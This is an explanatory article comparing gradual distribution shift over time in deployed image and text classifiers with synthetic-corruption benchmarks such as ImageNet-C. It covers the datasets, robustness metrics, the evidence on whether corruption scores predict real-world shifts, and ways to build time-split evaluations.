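# Gradual distribution shift over time in deployed classifiers, compared with synthetic corruptions

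## How gradual change over time differs from added noise and blur

A classifier is a program that assigns a label from a fixed list to an input, such as a photograph, a headline or a software file. Nearly all classifiers now learn from examples. Engineers collect labeled inputs, fit a model to most of them, test it on the rest and deploy it. The test results are a good guide to performance as long as new inputs resemble the collected ones, but that resemblance fades over months and years. Phones change shape, towns spread over farmland and students wear their hair differently, but the model still applies the rules it learned from the earlier examples. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Temporal shift is distribution shift that arises as time passes, and it is gradual when each period differs only a little from the one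 before.

Researchers have mostly tested robustness on photographs from an existing test set with computer-generated noise, blur or fog added, which are easier to produce than data collected over time. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, describe these synthetic corruptions as by far the most common benchmark for methods that adjust a model while it is in use. How far results on corrupted images apply to temporal shift depends on how similar the two kinds of change are.

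### Three ways for a distribution to move

Write x for an input and y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting that input together with that label. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability that label y is right for input x. P(y) is how common each class is, and P(x | y) is how often each input occurs within class y.

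A supermarket scale with a camera that recognises fruit and suggests the code for the till could face three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays fixed. For example, the shop might start to stock a yellower variety of apple, which is still an apple. In label shift, P(y) changes while each class keeps its appearance, as when customers weigh far more strawberries in June. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. If the shop moves to an organic supplier, bananas that look exactly like last week's may need a different code.

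Usage of these terms varies. Papers on adaptation also use "label shift" for a stream of test data that arrives sorted by class, for example all the trucks and then all the buses. Security papers often use "concept drift" for any temporal shift. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) defines the three kinds separately but notes that in practice they rarely occur in isolation.

### A corruption is a function applied to an old image

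A synthetic corruption takes an existing image x and a severity s and computes a new image:

x' = c(x, s)

The standard set comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, who wrote 15 such functions in four families (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each with five levels of severity, and applied them to the validation images of the object-recognition dataset ImageNet. They define a classifier's robustness to corruption as its average probability of being right on the altered image:

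E over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

where f is the classifier and (x, y) is a draw from the original distribution. The y on the right is the label of the clean photograph. Nobody looks at the blurred toucan and decides afresh what it is, so the label survives by construction.

A corruption function takes only the image and the severity as input. Because the class is not an input, the same code processes toucans and trucks, and class frequencies stay the same. Some classes may still be affected more than others. Blur, for example, does more harm where two classes differ only in fine texture. Severity also has to have a limit, because adding more and more noise would eventually turn the image into pure static, for which the label "toucan" no longer means anything. Hendrycks and Dietterich stop at level five.

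### Temporal shift is a sequence of distributions

For data that change over time there is no function to write down. What one has is a series of joint distributions P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on, one for each month or year. Schirmer and colleagues express gradualness as a bound on each step:

d(P_t, P_{t+1}) ≤ ε

Here d measures how far apart two distributions are and ε is small. If d is a proper distance, one that obeys the triangle inequality, the steps add up to at most

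d(P_1, P_{T+1}) ≤ T ε

so a long run of small steps can end a long way from the start. To put invented numbers on it, take d to be total variation distance, the share of examples one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. If each year's data differ from the previous year's by 2%, the data of 2013 can differ from those of 1970 by as much as 86%. They need not, since T ε is an upper limit and fashions sometimes return.

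P(x), P(y) and P(y | x) may all change over time. Schirmer and colleagues assume that at least P(x) does, because their method uses only unlabelled inputs. A pure concept shift could not be detected from such data, because P(x) stays the same and only the correct labels change.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark built from time-stamped data, uses a different test of gradualness. It allows neighbouring periods to have identical distributions, and it counts a dataset as gradual if a model's performance falls gradually from one period to the next. The two criteria can give different results. A new photo studio might change every background in a single year without affecting a classifier that ignores backgrounds, and a slow change might leave performance unchanged for a decade and then reduce it greatly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some sudden shifts remain in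 the benchmark.

### Information loss and structural change

Schirmer and colleagues argue that corruptions destroy information, and that a method that copes with them has to preserve an underlying signal that stays the same. They argue that temporal shifts arise from within the environment and "often encode structural change, not just information loss". Structural change here means change in what the classes contain, or in how they relate to the inputs.

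They leave the idea informal, but information theory makes half of it exact. Let I(x; y) be the mutual information between image and label, that is, how much seeing the image reduces one's uncertainty about the label. A corruption computes x' from x without consulting y, and the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, then guarantees

I(x'; y) ≤ I(x; y)

Blurring an image cannot add information about its class. No such limit applies when the data distribution shifts over time from P_1 to P_2. A photograph of a 2020 phone can be as sharp, and as easy for a person to recognise, as a photograph of a 2009 phone, but a classifier trained on older phones may still get it wrong.

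Every synthetically corrupted image has a clean original, so restoring it perfectly would remove the shift. A school portrait from 1985 has no 1955 original, and removing its noise only produces a cleaner portrait from 1985. This seems the most likely reason that adaptation methods that do well on corrupted images gained so much less when Schirmer and colleagues tested them on time-stamped images.

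"Information loss" describes some corruptions better than others. Pixelation and heavy JPEG compression discard detail, but a moderate change in brightness is largely reversible, and the elastic distortions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's set mostly move pixels around. A more reliable difference from gradual change is that a corruption preserves the label and is applied the same way regardless of class.

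### Four datasets that changed by themselves

Four collections recur in research on temporal shift, and between them they show most of what structural change can mean.

**School portraits.** Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues collected 949 scanned American high-school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013 for *A Century of Portraits* (2015) and kept the 37,921 portraits that face the camera. To make the Yearbook dataset, Yao and colleagues dropped the years before 1930, which had few portraits, and shrank the remaining 33,431 images to 32 by 32 grey pixels. The task is to predict whether the student is male or female.

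The format of the portraits hardly changes over the century, but the appearance of the people in them does. Ginosar and colleagues used an algorithm to find the most distinctive women's styles of each decade, which included finger waves in the 1930s, the "winged" flip and the bubble cut in the 1960s, and perms and bangs in the 1980s and 1990s. They also trained a neural network to predict the year of a woman's portrait out of 83 possible years. On portraits from 1982 to 2010, it predicted the exact year 11.31% of the time, against 1.20% by chance, with a median error of four years. Most of its confusions were between neighbouring years, which is a direct sign of gradual change.

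Their measurements of smiling show how such a change can mislead a classifier. They measured the curvature of the lips and found that smiles grew quickly from the 1900s to the 1950s, shrank somewhat into the 1960s and then grew again, and that women smiled more than men throughout. Within any one year, a broad smile is therefore some evidence that the student is female, but a smile of the same width becomes weaker evidence as everyone smiles more.

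The people being photographed also changed. The share of American 18-year-olds who finished high school rose from less than 10% in the early 1900s to almost 50% by the end of the 1960s. The standard high school left out most African American students until the middle of the century.

Researchers disagree about which kinds of shift the portraits show. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Gradual Domain Adaptation*, see covariate shift and label shift, citing a change in the sex ratio over the years. Holzinger and Colletti describe the ratio as roughly balanced over time and see covariate and concept shift. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the input. Hardly any whole portrait would deserve a different label in 1990 than in 1950, so there is little concept shift at that level. But the link between a single cue, such as the width of a smile, and the label plainly changes,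 and a network that relies on such cues is affected by that shift.

*Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset of over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries, labeled by the use of the land or building, such as shopping mall, road bridge or recreational facility. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for naturally occurring shifts, adapted the dataset to test models on later years and different regions. It attributes the change over time to human activity and environmental processes. The version that Yao and colleagues call FMoW-Time has 141,696 images from 2002 to 2017 in 62 categories.

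When a mall is built on a field, the new image gets a new label, but the rule that links images to labels stays the same. The mix of classes changes and, over many such cases, so does the look of each class and its surroundings. The typical image of a category defined by purpose can also change. "Recreational facility" covers both tennis courts and soccer fields, so its typical image depends on which of them people build. By contrast, concept shift happens when a building's use changes but it looks the same from above, so the same image needs a different label. Christie and colleagues mention such repurposing as one of the things that make labelling by eye difficult.

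**Product photographs.** Zhou and colleagues built Evolving-Image-Search (EVIS) from Google image results for five electronic products (mobile phone, laptop, tablet, television, electronic watch) and five vehicles (car, van, truck, bus, taxi). For every month from 2009 to 2020, a program searched for each name with the word "new" in front and saved the first 40 images it could download, for a total of 57,600. The search terms serve as labels, and nobody checked them. Zhou and colleagues kept the irrelevant results to imitate the noise of real use.

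The change in EVIS depends heavily on the class. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the images from 2009 to 2011 and estimated how fast its accuracy fell for each class afterwards. Accuracy fell most for phones, followed by tablets and laptops, while the decline for taxis was close to zero. A corruption function could not single out phones, because it has no information about which images show them. However, the measure captures anything that altered the search results, and the search engine's ranking may have changed over those twelve years along with the products.

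**Titles of research papers.** The arXiv dataset of Yao and colleagues contains about two million paper titles from 2007 to 2022, taken from the online archive arXiv, where researchers post papers under subject categories. The task is to predict a paper's primary category, one of 172, from its title alone. Yao and colleagues give the example of the phrase "neural network attack", which first belonged mainly to computer security and gradually became more common in machine learning. They cite an earlier title about the limitations of deep learning in adversarial settings, filed under security, and a later one about a "blackbox attack", filed under machine learning.

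This may be label shift, although the same words getting a new label looks like concept shift. Suppose that security and machine learning each produce 1,000 papers a year, and that the phrase appears in 2% of the security titles and 1% of the machine-learning titles. Then 20 of the 30 papers with the phrase belong to security, and "security" is the better guess. If machine learning grows to 5,000 papers a year while authors in both fields write as before, the count becomes 20 against 50, and "machine learning" is the better guess. P(y) has changed and P(x | y) has stayed the same, which is label shift, but by Bayes' rule P(y | x) has changed too. These numbers are invented, but Holzinger and Colletti describe the change in their own arXiv data, titles and abstracts from 2000 to 2025, as label and covariate shift. Yao and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not separate covariate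 from concept shift in any of their datasets.

### Gradual or sudden, structural or not

How fast a distribution shifts does not determine whether the change is structural or a corruption such as noise or blur. Either kind of change can be gradual or sudden, in deployment or in the laboratory.

Schirmer and colleagues, for example, built a stream of images from CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a dataset of small images in ten classes. The severity of each corruption rises from level one to level five, with 10,000 images at each level, while the classes stay the same.

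Yao and colleagues considered but excluded a dataset in which the change was sudden and probably structural. The task was to predict how strongly a drug binds to a target protein. Performance dropped abruptly in 2017, the first year after the training period, so the dataset failed their requirement that change be gradual. They did not establish the cause, but the obvious candidates are the new proteins and new classes of compounds that keep appearing in this field.

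| | Mainly loss of information | Structural change |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual** | Grease builds up on the lens of the supermarket scale; noise on CIFAR-10 images rises from severity one to five | Hairstyles and smiles in school portraits, 1930 to 2013 |
| **Sudden** | A knock puts the scale's camera out of focus | Probably the drug-binding data of 2017, with new compounds and proteins |

Rotating MNIST, a popular laboratory test, does not fit neatly into this table. It takes handwritten digits and turns them a little further in each period. Zhou and colleagues go from 0 to 90 degrees in 13 steps of about seven degrees. *Algorithms and Theory for Supervised Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes a similar construction, with rotations of up to 30, 60 or 120 degrees, as semi-synthetic and uses it alongside the portraits and the satellite images. The rotation is gradual and destroys almost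 no information, since one can turn the digit back. But like a corruption, it treats every class alike and leaves the label unchanged. Success on rotating digits shows that a method can follow small steps, but it is weak evidence that the method could follow changes in phones.

### Where the two kinds of change overlap

Synthetic corruptions model real events. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a physical cause for most of theirs, such as poor light for noise, bit errors for stray pixels, and ice on a lens for frost. Lenses age and get dirty, and organisations replace their cameras, so data collected over years will often contain both corruption-like and structural change.

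Ginosar and colleagues note that much of the earlier material in the school portraits has lower resolution and quality than recent photographs. In their experiment on dating portraits, they worried that the network would learn to recognise the photography or the scanning instead of the hairstyle, so they ran a noise filter over every image and kept training and test portraits from the same school at least ten years apart.

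The training and test images come partly from different satellites. Christie and colleagues used images from four satellites, including QuickBird, which fell out of orbit in 2015, and WorldView-3, which was launched in August 2014. *WILDS* trains on images from before 2013 and tests on images from 2016 onwards, so the training set cannot include WorldView-3 images and the test set cannot include QuickBird images. QuickBird's sharpest images resolved about 61 centimetres on the ground and WorldView-3's resolve about 31, although shrinking every image to 224 by 224 pixels probably hides part of the difference. Christie and colleagues also discarded roughly 30% of their candidate images as too cloudy, which removed much of the weather that a working system would encounter.

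In both collections, later images tend to be of higher quality. A corruption test changes quality in the opposite direction, from clean training data to damaged test data, so it does not reproduce even this part of the change.

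## Running a corruption test and judging what its score predicts

A corruption test counts a trained classifier's mistakes on damaged copies of images whose correct labels are known. The standard version is ImageNet-C, built with the 15 corruption functions of Hendrycks and Dietterich: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Applying each function at five severities to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images produces 3.75 million test images. CIFAR-10-C needs far less computing because its images are smaller.

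### From error rates to one number

The tester first measures the classifier's error rate on the clean images, E_clean, and then its error rate E_{s,c} for every corruption c at every severity s. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of the errors would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference model, for which they chose AlexNet, a network from 2012. If A_{s,c} is AlexNet's error rate, the corruption error is

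CE_c = (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c}) / (A_{1,c} + … + A_{5,c})

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE_c over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

Here is the calculation for two corruptions, with invented error rates in per cent:

| | Clean | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 | s = 5 | Sum of s = 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, new model | 20 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 300 |
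| Noise, reference | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 92 | 98 | 400 |
| Brightness, new model | 20 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 33 | 39 | 156 |
| Brightness, reference | 40 | 42 | 44 | 47 | 51 | 56 | 240 |

The corruption error is 300/400 = 75% for noise and 156/240 = 65% for brightness, so the mean is 70%. The new model looks a good deal more robust than the reference. But it also started with half as many errors on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich's second measure, the relative corruption error, subtracts the clean error first:

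Relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σ_s (A_{s,c} − A_clean)

This gives (300 − 100)/(400 − 200) = 100% for noise and (156 − 100)/(240 − 200) = 140% for brightness. The mean is 120%, so on average corruption lowers the new model's accuracy more than it lowers the reference's.

The same thing happened with real networks. ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its mCE was 76.7%, but its relative mCE was 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better general accuracy.

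Many later papers leave out the reference model and report accuracy averaged over the corrupted images. For example, *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C. Higher is better on this scale, and converting the figure to an mCE requires the reference model's errors.

### What speaks for the test

The main attraction of a corruption test is its low cost, since it reuses existing images and labels. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) point out in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that testing a classifier on naturally shifted images requires finding and labelling images that existing datasets do not cover. Anyone can also download the same corrupted files and get the same score for the same model.

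A corruption test is also a controlled experiment. The clean and foggy pictures show the same toucan in the same pose, so any rise in errors comes from the fog. The control is slightly imperfect because ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a noisy image also has a little compression damage. Photographs from different years differ in many ways at once, and nobody can vary one while holding the rest fixed.

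A model can also score better on corrupted images while doing worse on clean ones. When Hendrycks and Dietterich replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121, the clean error rose from 23.9% to 25.6%, but the mCE fell from 76.7% to 73.4%. That might be a good trade for a camera that has to work in the rain. Researchers still rely on the benchmark. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses ImageNet-C to test methods that adjust CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, while it is in use.

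### How a good score can mislead

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers to declare it if they do. They also supply four extra corruptions, such as speckle noise and spatter, so that people can tune their models without using the test corruptions. This protects the test less than it appears to, because most methods for improving corruption robustness rely on data augmentation, the addition of randomly altered copies of the training images, and an alteration can resemble a test corruption without being the same function.

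In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, for example, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained models on CIFAR-10 with various augmentations other than motion blur, then tested them on motion blur. Geometric augmentations helped a great deal, while colour augmentations did not help at all. The geometric ones helped because the training procedure overlays several altered copies of an image, and a few copies shifted sideways look much like a blur.

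To measure such resemblance, they used a network's internal features to describe how an alteration changes an average image. They defined the distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption as the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest of 100,000 alterations sampled from the scheme. They chose the closest one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mix of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mix was almost zero. They also trained models with each of the 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so models trained with closer augmentations tended to make fewer errors.

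Mintun and colleagues also built a second set of corruptions, chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Augmentation schemes designed for robustness did markedly worse on it, though some still beat ordinary training. So the progress on ImageNet-C was partly real and partly due to augmentations that resembled its corruptions. Siedel and colleagues sensibly report results on both sets.

Averaging over severities can also hide differences between models. Suppose that one model's errors under fog are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% at the five levels, and another's are 25, 27, 30, 33 and 35%. Both sets sum to 150, so the models get the same corruption error. But the first model would be better in a place with light mist, and the second in a place with thick fog.

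Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, show that the ranking of classifiers can change as a shift grows stronger. They used an image generator to make pictures in which a change of style or weather increases in steps, and tested more than 40 classifiers on them. As a painting style grew stronger, a standard vision transformer went from doing better than the other designs to doing worse. Generated images have their own peculiarities, but the ranking also changed when they applied the contrast corruption from ImageNet-C at seven levels. They recommend reporting accuracy at each level instead of a single average.

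The average over corruption types also depends on how each type is weighted. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but the mCE weights all 15 equally. For a satellite operator who worries about haze and never sees frosted glass, the score still gives the two equal weight.

The last problem is newer and comes from changes in training data. Blur and noise were unfamiliar to models trained on the 1.3 million fairly clean images of ImageNet, but many models now learn from hundreds of millions of web images, plenty of which are blurred, noisy or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. Using a standard distance between feature distributions, they also found that ImageNet-C was about 40 units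 from the web images, while their own new set of corruptions was about 70 units away.

The new set has six distortions strange enough to be rare on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with unrelated stickers. Of the 58 models tested, the better ones had similar scores near the maximum on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores differed widely on the new distortions. Familiarity with the distortions affects scores a lot. One large model's accuracy on a distortion that breaks the image into bent vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6% after further training on images with the six distortions, while its accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

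This matters to anyone who reads the score as a sign of robustness to unfamiliar inputs in general. It need not matter to someone who only wants a model that copes with blur, since a model that has seen blur in training does cope with it. Li and colleagues used highly artificial distortions so that the inputs would be unfamiliar again, and the best models still matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. But these distortions, such as a mosaic of stickers, resemble the way phones and hairstyles change even less than fog does.

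### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

Whether corruption scores predict behaviour on real shifts depends on the definition of robustness. The classic study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Its models are now old, but its way of separating robustness from accuracy is still useful.

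Take two models. Model A has 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one. Model B has 90% and 76%. B is better on both tests, yet it loses 14 points where A loses five. Taori and colleagues noticed that, for models trained in the ordinary way, accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy on a shifted test very well. They fitted a curve β to 78 such models, so that β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model with standard accuracy x. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

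ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

If the curve gave β(80%) = 68% and β(90%) = 80% (invented values), A would have an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −4.

A positive ρ does not make a model worth using. Training against crafted attacks gave models an average ρ of 6.7 points on one test with video frames, but for the ResNet-50 models among them, accuracy on the shifted frames was on average 8.5 points lower than without that training. The training had weakened the models, and they exceeded only the shifted accuracy expected of weak models. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the difference in shifted accuracy with and without the training, which they call relative robustness, and want both numbers to be positive.

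They then tested whether models that do well on corrupted images also have effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Among models with some special training or extra data, the correlation was 0.24, so performance on corrupted images explained about 6% of the variation in effective robustness. Results on the other natural shifts were similar. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average across corruptions, but training on them did not produce substantial effective robustness on the new datasets. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 percentage points to 7.5.

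### Evidence that corruption scores do carry over

Laugros and colleagues found much higher correlations than Taori and colleagues did. They tested 21 models on synthetic corruptions and on five natural test sets, including ImageNetV2, sketches and artistic renditions. ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, a set of sequences of slightly altered images, had average correlations of 0.70 and 0.65 with the natural sets. On ImageNetV2 alone, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.92, compared with 0.24 in Taori and colleagues' study.

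Much of the gap probably comes from how robustness is measured. Laugros and colleagues define it as the raw drop in accuracy, ordinary accuracy minus shifted accuracy. If more accurate models tend to lose less under both kinds of shift, the two drops will correlate even when the corruption test adds no information beyond ordinary accuracy. They state that their models have comparable ordinary accuracies, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large network pretrained on extra data, so this explanation is hard to rule out.

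Their more durable result is that a varied and balanced set of corruptions correlates better with the natural sets. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories according to whether training on one protects against another. The average correlation with the natural sets was 0.67 for six corruptions drawn from only two categories, 0.72 for six drawn from all six categories, and 0.75 for 18 drawn evenly from all six. When they checked the categories, they found that the correlation between robustness to two corruptions averaged 0.67 within a category and 0.10 across categories, so even among synthetic corruptions, a model's robustness to one kind is a poor predictor of its robustness to another.

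The strongest evidence that corruption tests can stand in for real conditions comes from street scenes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models, which assign a class such as road or car to every pixel. The models had all been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity three, and on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

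| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, and *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same university, reaches the same conclusion. The correlation of 0.759 is useful evidence for ranking models by how they cope with bad weather. These are again correlations of raw performance, so they may partly reflect some models being better at everything. That cannot be the whole explanation, since it should have raised the correlations for fog and night as well.

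The individual rows show that a corruption's name is a poor basis for choosing it. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog about twice as well as synthetic fog did. Synthetic snow predicted best, even though it looks unlike real snow to a person. Brightness predicted worst, which is less surprising because night brings headlights, lit windows and deep shadow, and a change in overall brightness adds none of them. Only a comparison with real photographs could show which of these corruptions to trust.

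### Why success in bad weather may not carry over to new phones

ACDC shows regions and scenes similar to those in Cityscapes. The weather and light differ, but the cars, roads and pedestrians are much the same. A corruption test also changes how a scene looks while keeping the objects in it the same, which is probably one reason it works as well as it does. Structural change alters the objects themselves, which both tests hold fixed.

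One can make this more exact by treating an image as the product of two ingredients, x = g(z, n), where z is what the picture shows and n is the conditions under which someone took it. A corruption test keeps the old mix of contents z and changes n. The ideal model for this test ignores n altogether, so its answer depends only on the contents:

f(g(z, n)) = h(z)

Such a model is exactly as accurate on corrupted images as on clean ones. But the test evaluates h only on contents from the training period, so h(z) could be anything for a phone design that did not yet exist. Two models can be unaffected by fog and still differ completely on phones made ten years later.

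A classifier that recognises phones by their rows of buttons could get an excellent corruption score, because the buttons are large and regular enough to stay recognisable under a fair amount of blur and noise. If manufacturers then drop the buttons, another model that relies on a finer detail that persists could do better on every later phone, despite doing worse on every corruption.

By this argument, a corruption score need not predict performance after structural change, but it still could. Training on more varied data, for instance, might well improve both. Measuring how often the two go together requires data from different times.

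### What is known about corruption scores and later data

The nearest large body of evidence concerns ordinary accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on each of several datasets and compared their accuracy on in-distribution and shifted data. One dataset was the *WILDS* version of the satellite images, whose test images are several years newer than its training images. The 162 models lost accuracy on the newer images, measured in the worst-performing region of the world, but kept nearly the same order. In-distribution accuracy predicted this later accuracy with an R² of 0.984, on a scale that stretches percentages near 0 and 100.

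A corruption score can add little on this dataset because in-distribution accuracy already accounts for 98% of the variation in future accuracy between models. Such a score could correlate strongly with future accuracy just by tracking in-distribution accuracy, as some corruption scores do. On CIFAR-10-C, Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.990 between clean accuracy and accuracy under fog, and 0.940 for brightness. Accuracy under Gaussian noise did not fit this pattern, so a noise score contains information that clean accuracy lacks, but that information may not help predict accuracy on later data.

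The satellite result may not hold everywhere, because it comes from one dataset and combines a change of time with a focus on the worst region. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy on tissue images from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can make the models with the best in-distribution accuracy do worst after the shift. This might happen with product photographs whose labels are unchecked, such as those in EVIS. A second measure of robustness would be valuable in such cases, if a good one existed.

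There seems to be no published study that scores many models on a corruption benchmark and correlates the scores with their accuracy on data from after the training cutoff. Taori and colleagues did not test this, since none of their seven natural shifts separates older from newer data by date. The experiment would not be hard to run on the satellite images or the school portraits. It would involve corrupting the held-out images from the training period, testing every model on those and on the later images, and computing effective robustness for both. The useful correlation would be between the two effective robustness values, since ordinary accuracy alone could produce a high correlation between the raw scores.

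## Building a test from time-stamped data

A test of future accuracy requires labelled examples from at least two periods, with older ones for training and newer ones for testing. The main difficulty is deciding which examples belong in each set.

### From timestamps to a test set

The first step is to choose a timestamp, since one example can have several. A photograph has the date it was taken, the date it was uploaded and perhaps the date an expert labelled it. For the input, the relevant date is when a deployed classifier would have received it. Yao and colleagues sorted the paper titles in their dataset by the date of update, so a title from 2008 can count as data from 2015 if its entry changed that year. This probably explains their odd yearly counts of 69,400 titles in 2008, 229,161 in 2009 and 56,295 in 2010. Old titles in the test period make the test easier than it should be.

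Sometimes the right date is too coarse or missing. The hospital records in the same benchmark give the year of admission only as a three-year block, to protect patients' privacy, which rules out a yearly test. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets that researchers commonly use to test models on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). They judged that 53 of them might drift with time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a split by date.

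The date of each label also matters, because labels can be corrected later. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of Android malware detectors, used no apps from after December 2016, partly because antivirus verdicts on a new app take about a year to settle. A strict test would also train the detector only on verdicts that existed at the training cutoff, since a real detector could not have learned from later corrections.

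The next step is to choose the horizon, which is how long the model has to last before somebody replaces it. A shop that retrains its fruit scale every January needs to know the scale's accuracy up to twelve months ahead, and an average over ten years would be of little use. The test periods should be short enough to show a decline within the horizon, but each needs enough examples for a stable estimate. Pendlebury and colleagues used one-month periods, nearly all with more than 1,000 apps. With 1,000 examples and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a one-point drop from one month to the next may be chance.

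The cut between training and test data should fall where a real deployment might have started. Yao and colleagues instead tried cuts that left between 40% and 80% of the data for training, and kept the one with the largest gap between in-distribution and future accuracy. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to be hard, but it overstates the loss to expect from a cut at an arbitrary date. It also helps to state the cut exactly. Yao and colleagues describe their cut for the satellite images in three different ways, and their image counts add up only if the training data runs through the end of 2012.

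Before training, evaluators set aside some of the data from every training period, typically a random 10%. Accuracy on this held-out set is the in-distribution accuracy. Without it, a future accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret, because the model may have started at 98% or at 81%. Near-duplicates must not be split between the training and held-out sets. For example, the satellite benchmark never puts images of the same location in both.

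### One cut or many

Yao and colleagues offer two protocols. Their main one, Eval-Fix, uses a single cut. One trains a model on the data up to the cut, measures its accuracy R_t in each later period t, and reports the mean and the minimum over the n test periods:

Avg = (1/n) Σ_t R_t

Worst = min_t R_t

The mean of the per-period scores gives every period the same weight, regardless of size. One dataset of news headlines has 11,721 from 2016 and only 3,890 from 2018, so each 2018 headline counts about three times as much as one from 2016. This is reasonable if every year of use matters equally. The minimum shows a bad year that the mean would hide, but if there are many small periods, the lowest score will tend to be too low by chance.

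Eval-Fix needs only one training run, but the result depends on one cut. The other protocol, Eval-Stream, moves the cut forward one period at a time and tests each model on the next K periods. Let R_{t,j} be the accuracy in period j of the model trained up to period t, and let T be the number of cuts. Then

Avg_stream = (1/(T K)) Σ_t Σ_{j=t+1…t+K} R_{t,j}

Worst_stream = (1/T) Σ_t min_{j=t+1…t+K} R_{t,j}

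Yao and colleagues set the horizon, K, to ten years for the school portraits, six for the satellite images and paper titles, and three for the headlines. Near the end of the data, fewer than K periods remain, so one has to stop moving the cut or average over fewer periods. Worst_stream averages the worst cases across cuts, so many good results can hide a very bad one. The single lowest value is therefore worth reporting too.

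Eval-Stream is closer to the practice of engineers who update their models often. It requires more training, because every cut needs a new or updated model.

### The drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti keep all the values R_{t,j} in a table they call a temporal drift matrix. They divide the timeline into periods and randomly assign 70% of each period's examples to training and 30% to testing, using the same split for every model. They train the model in row i on the training examples from periods 1 to i, then test it on the held-out 30% from those periods and on all the examples from every later period.

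Here is an invented matrix for three periods, with accuracies in per cent:

| | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained up to period 1 | 92 | 84 | 76 |
| Trained up to period 2 | 91 | 93 | 86 |
| Trained up to period 3 | 90 | 92 | 94 |

The in-distribution score is the mean of the diagonal, where the test period is the last training period. The future score is the mean of all cells to the right of the diagonal, and the decay is the difference between the two:

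In-distribution = (92 + 93 + 94)/3 = 93

Future = (84 + 76 + 86)/3 = 82

Decay = 93 − 82 = 11 points

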